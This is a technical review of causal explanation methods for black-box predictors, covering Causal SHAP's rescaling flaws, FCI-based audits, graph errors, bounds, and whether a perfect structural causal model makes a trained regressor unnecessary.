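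The tests on real data used patients with irritable bowel syndrome and with colorectal cancer. Ng and colleagues added the inputs one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and measured how well the model separated the two classes at each step. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, Causal SHAP averaged 0.859 for irritable bowel syndrome and 0.627 for colorectal cancer. The best method without a causal graph got 0.859 and 0.626. The standard deviations over five runs were about 0.02, so these results show no advantage for Causal SHAP. A method can also do well on this test by ranking predictive inputs highly, whether they are causes or symptoms of the outcome.

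Causal discovery took little computing time. On the bowel data, PC ran in 0.26 seconds and IDA in 1.56 seconds, while the attributions took 366 seconds. Ng and colleagues leave hidden variables and uncertainty about the graph to future work.

### What the rescaled scores mean

The weights measure effects on the outcome Y, while the Shapley values they multiply measure changes in the prediction f(x), so it isn't obvious what the product measures.

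In one simple case, the inputs are independent, the model is f = x₁ + 2x₂, and the outcome has the same coefficients. For x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, the marginal, conditional and causal rules all give (4, 6). Causal SHAP multiplies these scores by weights of ⅓ and ⅔, giving 4/3 and 4, and then rescales them to (2.5, 7.5). It counts the larger coefficient of X₂ twice, in the Shapley value and again in the weight.

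The weights also depend on units unless the user standardises the inputs. If the user records X₁ in centimetres instead of metres, its effect per unit falls from 1 to 0.01. The scores become about (0.03, 9.97), although the predictions are the same.

Rescaling can even reverse the signs of the scores. In the same model, let x₁ = 6 and x₂ = −2.5. The first input raises the prediction by 6 and the second lowers it by 5, for a total of 1. After weighting, the scores are 2 and −3.33, which add up to −1.33. To make them add up to 1, we multiply each by −0.75, so the first input gets −1.5 although it raised the prediction, and the second gets 2.5 although it lowered it.

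Ng and colleagues prove that, before rescaling, an input's score can't fall if the model responds more strongly to that input. Rescaled scores can fall, although they write that it is easy to see the same result holds for them. If the model's coefficient on x₁ rises from 1 to 1.5 and nothing else changes, the rescaled score of X₁ falls from −1.5 to −36.

The scores still add up to the right total, and any input without a path to the outcome in the learned graph still gets a score of zero. In the breakfast example, neither input has such a path, so all the effects are zero and the formula for the weights divides zero by zero.

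### Putting the prediction into the graph

The assumption of no hidden causes is especially hard to defend for models that classify images. Their inputs are pixels, but people want explanations in terms of features such as the shape of a wing, and nobody can be sure they have listed every feature that matters. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2025) therefore uses FCI, an algorithm related to PC that allows hidden common causes.

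They treat the model's prediction as one more variable in the graph. The only causal knowledge they impose is that the prediction doesn't affect the content of the image. FCI then draws three kinds of link between a feature and the prediction:

| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Feature → prediction | The feature affects the prediction, directly or through other features |
| Feature ↔ prediction | The feature doesn't affect the prediction, but they share a hidden cause |
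| Feature ∘→ prediction | The feature may affect the prediction, but a hidden cause can't be ruled out |

This needs only the model's predictions and a set of images with labelled features, so an outside auditor could do it without access to the model.

To test the method, Sani and colleagues generated images of bars, circles and triangles and trained a classifier whose predictions depended only on the horizontal and vertical bars. Horizontal bars and circles both made triangles more likely. When the horizontal bars were left out of the data given to FCI, the algorithm correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the prediction and triangles as related to the prediction only through a hidden cause.

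Circles affect triangles, so if triangles affected the prediction, circles would be correlated with the prediction too. They aren't, so the link between triangles and the prediction must come from something else. This also shows the user that an important feature is missing.

Real images have no known graph to compare with, so Sani and colleagues repeated the analysis on resampled data and counted how often each feature appeared as a cause or possible cause. For a classifier that sorts birds into nine groups, wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape appeared most often. For a pneumonia classifier trained on chest X-rays, it was fluid around the lung, collapsed lung tissue and infiltration (cloudy areas in the lung).

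These features make sense, but finding them consistently doesn't show that they are accurate, because a false assumption can produce the same mistake in every sample. Another problem is that the 120 X-ray images without pneumonia came from patients whose reports listed no findings, so every labelled abnormality occurs only in the pneumonia images. Any abnormality that is common in those images will therefore be related to the predictions of a reasonably accurate model.

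Even when the method works, it leaves much undetermined. In the X-ray data, the links from the three main findings were classified as definite causes in some samples and only possible causes in others. Sani and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusions are weak when the data can't rule out hidden causes anywhere. The graph also gives no effect sizes and doesn't explain individual predictions, so a user can learn from it which features deserve an attribution, but not how much credit each should get.

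### Corrupting a graph that was right

Discovery algorithms and databases both produce graphs with missing, reversed and superfluous arrows. Michiels and colleagues measured how much each kind of error matters for causal integrated gradients, which passes credit from an input back to its causes. On their simulated gene data, the method scored 97.8 out of 100 with the right graph (a random ranking scores 0). The researchers then corrupted the arrows among the main regulatory genes:

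| Corruption | 25% of arrows | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False arrows added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| True arrows removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| True arrows reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |

Corrupting the arrows among background genes made almost no difference, with scores of at least 96 in every test. The method therefore needs a correct graph only around the genes that matter, but a user who is looking for those genes doesn't know which part of the graph has to be correct.

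Michiels and colleagues suggest that adding a false arrow to the graph does little harm because the surrogate model has no real relationship to fit, so the false cause's weight ends up near zero. But removing or reversing an arrow loses information that fitting can't restore.

Why reversing is worse than removing is easy to see in the chain with f = x₁ + 2x₂, x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3:

| Graph | Credit of X₁ | Credit of X₂ |
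|---|---|---|
| Correct (X₁ → X₂) | 8 | 2 |
| Arrow removed | 4 | 6 |
| Arrow reversed | 2.5 | 7.5 |

If the graph omits the arrow from X₁ to X₂, X₁ loses its indirect credit of 4. If the graph reverses the arrow, X₁ also loses 1.5 of its direct credit to X₂, because the surrogate models part of X₁'s value as an effect of X₂.

The tolerance for false arrows has limits. A surrogate gives a false cause no weight only if that input adds no information about the effect once the real causes are known. A hidden common cause, as with obesity and sleep apnoea, breaks this condition. People are also more likely to draw a false arrow between two correlated inputs than between two random genes. False arrows may affect other methods more, as they did asymmetric Shapley values with XOR.

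### Leaving out a cause

In a separate test, Michiels and colleagues selected inputs with two direct causes, removed one cause from the graph, and compared the resulting indirect credit with the credit from the true mechanisms. The median error rose from about 29% of the correct credit with both causes present to 79% for linear mechanisms and 74% for mechanisms in which the causes interact.

None of the 33 linear cases had an error above 50% when the graph included both causes, but 39 of 48 did when one was missing. Removing a cause deletes its whole contribution, which is a large loss for any mechanism. The missing cause's influence is included in the direct credit of the input it affects, where it looks like that input's own contribution.

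### Reporting all the surviving graphs

If the data are consistent with several graphs, one can report the scores for each. In *Improving Local Explainability by Learning Causal Graphs from Data*, Roos, Gerwinn and colleagues (2026) learn an equivalence class of graphs and compute causal Shapley values for every graph in it. For the running example, the scores are (2, 4) and (0, 6), so a user could report that X₁ gets between 0 and 2 and X₂ between 4 and 6. Causal SHAP would replace such a list with one number.

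Computing the list takes less work than it seems, because many graphs imply the same effects for an intervention. Three inputs that are all linked to one another have six possible graphs, but the effect of setting X₁ depends only on which of the other two inputs are its direct causes, so v({1}) can take at most four values. Roos and colleagues use such equivalences in two faster algorithms.

In their tests on synthetic and real data, the resulting explanations were more consistent with the true causal effects than those of methods that ignore causal relations. Even when the algorithm learned the wrong class, in most settings the scores were on average closer to the true causal Shapley values than marginal and conditional scores were. For someone who already wants causal Shapley values, this suggests that an imperfect learned graph is usually better than none.

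However, a range over an equivalence class does not account for hidden causes. Suppose each unit of X₁ raises X₂ by 1, but a hidden cause reduces the observed association to 0.5. The correct causal scores are then (4, 2), and both fall outside the reported range.

### Bounds and sensitivity to hidden causes

When hidden causes make an effect impossible to compute exactly, the data can still limit how large or small it could be. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) points out that existing methods for finding such bounds assume a known graph or equivalence class. Combining the bounds from all possible graphs would remove this assumption, but that quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. The paper instead trains a neural network on many simulated causal models to estimate bounds for a new dataset directly.

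Nobody seems to have published bounds of this kind for causal Shapley values. Witter and colleagues explain that software for do-Shapley values has to stop with an error if any value it needs is not identifiable. But a Shapley value is a weighted sum of the values v(S), so bounds on those values would give bounds on the score. In the running example, if v({1}) is between 0 and 4, the score of X₁ is between 0 and 2. With many inputs, the uncertainties add up and the bounds could become too wide to be useful.

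*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem by bounding how important an input would be if the model also had access to some missing variables. Each possible value of the missing variables has its own best predictor of the outcome from the recorded inputs. The user sets an upper limit on the error that any of these predictors would have on the whole dataset, so the set of models within that limit must contain all of them. The lowest and highest importance of the input in that set, with some corrections, bound its true importance.

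Omitting variables can greatly change how important a feature appears. In credit data, the share of a person's accounts that carry a balance seemed clearly important for predicting default when it was the only input, but its importance was no longer distinguishable from zero after the researchers added other variables. An external risk score remained important throughout. These bounds concern prediction, not causation, so a symptom could get a high lower bound. They also depend on the user's limit, which can't be confirmed from the recorded data.

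A sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change a conclusion. Such analyses are common in studies of treatment effects, but there seems to be no published version for causal Shapley values. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) divides the bias in an estimated effect among the confounders that the user has measured, rather than hidden ones, and describes itself as complementary to sensitivity analysis.

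For a small linear model, one can do the analysis by hand. Suppose a user of the running example believes that X₁ affects X₂, but a hidden cause accounts for a share h of their association. Setting X₁ to 4 then raises the expected prediction by 4(1 − h), and the causal scores are

$$\phi_1 = 2(1 - h), \qquad \phi_2 = 4 + 2h$$

These are the scores for the chain when h is 0 and for the hidden confounder when h is 1. A user who thinks a hidden cause might explain up to half of the association can report a score between 1 and 2 for X₁, which at least shows how much the score depends on that judgement.

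## Whether a perfect causal model would make the black-box regressor unnecessary

Suppose a user is certain of the causal graph and also knows every mechanism and the distribution of the noise. It then seems odd to go on explaining the trained model f. The argument that f is now unnecessary goes like this:

1. A full SCM that includes the outcome Y determines how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs. One can therefore calculate E[Y | x], the average outcome among cases with inputs x.
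2. No other function of the inputs predicts Y with a smaller average squared error.
3. The SCM also gives the effects of interventions, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. One can't get these from f alone.
4. So anyone who could supply this SCM to explain f never needed to train f.

Step 2 is a standard result. If a model predicts g(x), its average squared error is

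$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - g(X))^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X])^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] - g(X))^2\bigr]$$

The first term on the right is the same for every model, and the second is zero only if g(x) equals E[Y | x]. A regressor trained on squared error is an attempt to approximate E[Y | x] from data.

### The breakfast model as a predictor

The breakfast example of Martin and Haufe is small enough to try this out. Blood glucose is G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U, where the noise U has variance 100 and 15% of patients have diabetes. Let r = G − 85 − 0.4·C be the part of the reading that the baseline and the breakfast don't explain. It averages 0 without diabetes and 40 with it. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds of diabetes:

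$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1 \mid C, G)}{P(Y=0 \mid C, G)} = \ln\frac{0.15}{0.85} + \frac{r^2 - (r-40)^2}{200} = \ln\frac{0.15}{0.85} - 8 + 0.4\,r$$

For a patient with an average breakfast of 60 and a reading of 139, r is 30 and the probability of diabetes is about 0.91, calculated without any training. A doctor who diagnoses diabetes whenever the probability exceeds one half will misdiagnose about 1.5% of patients, and no other rule based on these two inputs does better.

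Under the same SCM, setting breakfast to any value leaves the average risk at 0.15. If this patient had skipped breakfast, her reading would have been 24 lower, at 115, but r would still be 30 and her estimated risk still 0.91. Someone who has only the predictor, and enters a breakfast of 0 but keeps the old reading of 139, gets a risk above 0.9999.

Multiplied out, the log-odds are −43.73 + 0.4·G − 0.16·C. This is an ordinary logistic regression, and a data scientist with enough past patients would arrive at nearly the same three numbers without any causal knowledge. But those numbers leave out a lot. They would be exactly the same if the true equation were

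$$G = 100 + 0.4\,C + 10\,Y + U$$

with a noise variance of 25. Diabetes would then raise glucose by 10 instead of 40, so a doctor can't tell from f how far curing the disease would lower the reading.

In this example, then, the argument works. Whether it works elsewhere depends on what the causal model includes and where it comes from.

### A perfect model of the inputs is not enough

Most methods that explain f don't need Y in the causal model. For causal Shapley values, the user supplies the causal relations among the inputs, and f maps those inputs to a prediction. A perfect causal model of the season, temperature, wind and humidity in Washington would not predict how many people will rent a bike.

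This is true even when the outcome affects an input. In the breakfast example, we can treat diabetes as part of the noise in glucose:

$$G = 91 + 0.4\,C + U', \qquad U' = 40\,Y - 6 + U$$

This equation gives the right distribution of glucose for every breakfast somebody might set. But it doesn't separate patients who have diabetes from those who don't, so nobody could use it for diagnosis.

Step 4 of the argument therefore applies only if the explanation requires an SCM that includes Y. Methods that explain the outcome, such as do-Shapley values, do include Y in the graph, but their formula doesn't contain f, so they don't explain the black box.

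### Where the mechanisms come from

Heskes and colleagues object that having a full SCM is unrealistic. This doesn't refute the argument, which is conditional on having one, but it raises the question of what happens when the SCM is only nearly right.

Suppose the doctor has the right graph but thinks that each unit of carbohydrate raises glucose by 0.2 instead of 0.4. She also sets the baseline to 97, so that her SCM predicts the correct average reading. For a patient who ate 110 units of carbohydrate at breakfast and has a reading of 150, her SCM gives a risk of 93%, but the correct risk is 21%. A logistic regression trained on past patients wouldn't make this mistake, because it learns how much weight to give breakfast from patients whose diagnosis is known.

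She could estimate the 0.4 from data too, but that is also a regression. When there are many inputs and the mechanisms aren't linear, researchers often use black-box regressors to estimate them. In *Do-PFN*, Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) built reference models that had the true causal graph of each test problem, and filled in the mechanisms with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables.

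*Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026) reports preliminary tests of similar black-box networks inside doubly robust estimators, which combine weights with a regression. On complex simulated data, these estimators estimated causal effects more accurately than every conventional regression method in the comparison.

If the inputs are the direct causes of Y and there are no hidden confounders, the regressor E[Y | x] is the SCM's mechanism for Y, averaged over its noise. Building the SCM then includes training f. If the mechanism is a large neural network, it is as hard to interpret as f.

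Even a short formula does not determine how to divide a prediction among the inputs. For the patient with a breakfast of 110 and a reading of 150, six attribution methods gave glucose scores between 0 and 0.47, although all six used the exact equation. A perfect SCM supplies the numbers that any attribution method needs, but the user still has to choose the method.

### A model already in use

A better model doesn't explain the decisions a hospital has already made using f. Suppose f ignores the breakfast but is otherwise as good as possible. It gives the patient above a risk of 92% instead of the correct 21%. With the SCM, the hospital can see that f is far off. This helps because the patient's later diagnosis would show only whether she had diabetes, not what her risk was. But to find out *why* f gave 92%, somebody has to examine f and notice that changing the breakfast doesn't change its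 output.

People who are owed an explanation also need one of f itself. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) cites the right in the EU's AI Act to "clear and meaningful explanations" from those who deploy AI in high-risk settings. An applicant whom f turned down would hardly be satisfied with an account of how a better model would have decided.

### When the exact answer is too slow

We got the 0.91 by reasoning backwards from the reading to the disease. That was easy because the noise was normally distributed and there was only one unknown. In general, an SCM is easy to run only forwards, from causes to effects.

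We can still get a prediction by simulating many patients, keeping those who match the real one, and counting how many of them have diabetes. But if a match needs a breakfast within 1 unit of 60 and a reading within 1 unit of 139, only about one simulated patient in 4,000 qualifies. Collecting 1,000 matches therefore takes about 4 million simulations, and each additional input makes matches rarer.

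One obvious solution is to train a regressor on patients simulated by the perfect causal model, though there are better algorithms. The regressor is slow to train but then gives an answer almost immediately. In this approach, the causal model provides the black box's training data rather than replacing it.

### Which predictors allow what-if questions

A user without a full SCM may still want to know what f would have predicted if a person had been different in some way. *From Black-box to Causal-box* (Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim, 2025) studies which kinds of model make this possible. In its example, a model rates how attractive people look in photographs. Each photograph depends on features such as gender, smiling and high cheekbones, and smiling also affects the cheekbones.

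They call a class of models causally interpretable for a question if any two models in the class that agree on all the observed data also agree on the answer. Models that work directly from the image never qualify. Suppose one such model responds to the smile, another responds to a hidden cause of smiling, and the smile and its cause always occur together in the data. The two models then agree on the rating of every photograph. But if we ask how they would have rated a smiling person without the smile, only the first model's rating changes.

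Replacing the image with a list of features isn't always enough either. Suppose a model gives a high rating to anyone who smiles or has high cheekbones, and a man has both. If he hadn't smiled, his rating would depend on whether his cheekbones still counted as high. Suppose also that cheekbones count as high for 60% of people who smile and 30% of people who don't.

If the two cases depend on unrelated traits, the probability that he keeps his high rating is 0.3. If everyone with high cheekbones when serious also has them when smiling, it is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The graph and the data are the same in both cases. (The paper gives 0.2 for the first, but the probabilities it specifies give 0.3.)

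Hwang and colleagues prove that a class of models qualifies exactly when it uses only the features that the question changes and features that those do not affect. For questions about smiling, the modeller has to leave out the cheekbones, which smiling affects. The modeller can then change the smile, keep the other features as they are, and read off the new prediction. This requires knowing which features smiling affects, but not the rest of the graph or any of the mechanisms.

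Leaving out an input can make it possible to estimate a model's counterfactual predictions, but it can also make the model less accurate. In a test with images of coloured digits, the digit affected a bar at the top of the image. The model that used the digit, the colour and the bar was the most accurate, but the researchers could not reliably estimate what it would have predicted for a different digit. When they left out the bar, they could make that estimate reliably, but the model was less accurate.

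In the breakfast example, glucose is an effect of breakfast, so a regressor that can answer causal questions about breakfast can't use glucose. Without it, the regressor can't distinguish between people and predicts 15% for everybody. With the full SCM, we could say what would have happened without the breakfast while still using the glucose reading. This is a stronger reason to want a perfect causal model than its accuracy, which a good regressor can match.

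In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) arrange a model's features according to real-world causal mechanisms. They report that the model responds better to interventions with no loss of accuracy. This is compatible with the trade-off, because arranging features causally doesn't guarantee that a what-if question has only one answer.

### Predictors trained on simulated causal models

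The argument assumes that a causal model and a black-box regressor are different things. Some recent neural networks are a bit of both. Robertson and colleagues trained theirs, Do-PFN, as follows:

1. Draw a random SCM and simulate a table of ordinary cases from it.
2. In the same SCM, set one variable with two possible values (the treatment) from outside, and simulate the outcomes.
3. Train the network to predict these outcomes from the table, the value of the treatment and the other features of each case before treatment.
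4. Repeat for millions of SCMs.

A user then enters a real table, and the network predicts the outcome under do() without a causal graph. In tests on six kinds of simulated problem, with 100 datasets each, Do-PFN was about as accurate as the reference models that had the true graph. A network that Robertson and colleagues trained to predict ordinary outcomes from the same kinds of SCM did significantly worse, so training on simulated interventions improved accuracy. They also tested Do-PFN on two real datasets, but took the correct answers from models based on widely accepted graphs, not from experiments.

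The network's causal knowledge depends on assumptions that its developers put into the prior, the distribution from which they draw the simulated SCMs. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) notes that such networks differ mainly in the causal structures built into their priors.

Do-PFN's broad prior includes SCMs whose effects are not identifiable. CausalPFN, a similar network, assumes that the recorded features account for all the common causes of the treatment and the outcome. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) leaves it to the user to establish from subject knowledge that an effect is identifiable, and uses the network only to estimate it.

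*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) shows how much this matters. It compares errors when all common causes are on record and when one is hidden but the data include a step between the treatment and the outcome:

| Method | Common causes recorded | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.208 | 0.485 |
| Do-PFN | 0.360 | 0.368 |
| Ordinary regressors in a formula suited to the case | 0.143 | 0.227 |

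CausalPFN does well when its assumption holds and badly when it doesn't, while Do-PFN is mediocre in both cases. Ordinary black-box regressors have the smallest errors, but only because someone knew which formula to plug their predictions into.

Flaxman and colleagues leave out f. Their network, FADO, takes a table and estimates an effect for every input. The effect is how far the average outcome moves, in standard deviations of the outcome, when somebody sets the input to one standard deviation above its mean instead of one below. They drew the training data from 11 families of SCMs.

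They prove that if several SCMs fit the data equally well, the best possible network of this type outputs the average of their effects, weighted by the prior. As with the averaged effects in Causal SHAP, this average can be wrong for every one of those SCMs, and more data won't correct it.

In simulations with linear mechanisms, FADO's estimates correlated at 0.98 with the true effects when the noise was not Gaussian, but only at 0.79 when it was. SHAP's correlation was about 0.5 in both cases, as expected from a method that explains a predictor. FADO also beat do-Shapley values computed from the true SCM in three of five families, but this comparison means little because a do-Shapley value averages over many combinations of interventions, while the test scored the effect of a single intervention.

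FADO did worse in a test with real data. In a marketing experiment, a company had sent e-mails to randomly chosen customers and recorded who visited its website. The researchers added a column made by adding noise to the outcome, so it couldn't affect the outcome. FADO gave this column an effect of 1.03 and the e-mail an effect of −0.01, although the e-mail was the real cause.

FADO did better on 124 other randomised trials that had no such column. Its estimates for the treatment correlated at 0.85 with the trial results, compared with 0.96 for CausalPFN, which is designed for this task. Flaxman and colleagues consider FADO reliable for ranking inputs, but not for estimating the size of an effect.

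In *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction*, Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues (2026) trained one network for ordinary predictions, interventions and what-if questions, which can be used with or without a causal graph. On simulated data from outside the prior, supplying the true graph reduced the squared error from 0.765 to 0.739 for interventions and from 0.607 to 0.572 for what-if questions. For ordinary predictions, the error was almost the same without the graph (0.537) as with it (0.538). This supports the view that people who only want predictions lose little by not knowing the graph.

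Some black-box regressors learn from causal models, which further blurs the distinction between the two. *DCD-PFN* (2026) says that networks for ordinary prediction such as TabPFN also learn from priors based on SCMs, and it describes Do-PFN's approach as "black-box fitting". A user of Do-PFN gets an estimate of what an intervention would do, but can't inspect the causal model behind it, if there is one. Robertson and colleagues think the network may first work out the causal structure and then adjust for it, but they leave checking this to future work.

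### How far the claim holds

For someone who has a perfect SCM that includes Y, whether f is unnecessary depends on what it is for:

| Purpose | Is f unnecessary? |
|---|---|
| Predicting Y in new cases | Yes, unless the SCM is too slow |
| Deciding what to change in the world | Yes, and f alone was never enough |
| Explaining or auditing decisions made with f | No |

For the first two purposes, a user with only a causal graph and a table of past cases will usually need regressors to estimate the mechanisms or the effects, and may well use black-box ones.

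Someone who believes their SCM is close to perfect can test this by comparing its accuracy with f's on new cases. A perfect SCM can't do worse than f, except by chance. If f is clearly more accurate, the SCM has a wrong mechanism or lacks something that f has learned from the data.

Equal accuracy proves much less. Diabetes adds 40 to the reading in one equation for glucose and 10 in the other, yet both give the same prediction for every patient. Finding out which equation is right requires looking at the glucose readings themselves.
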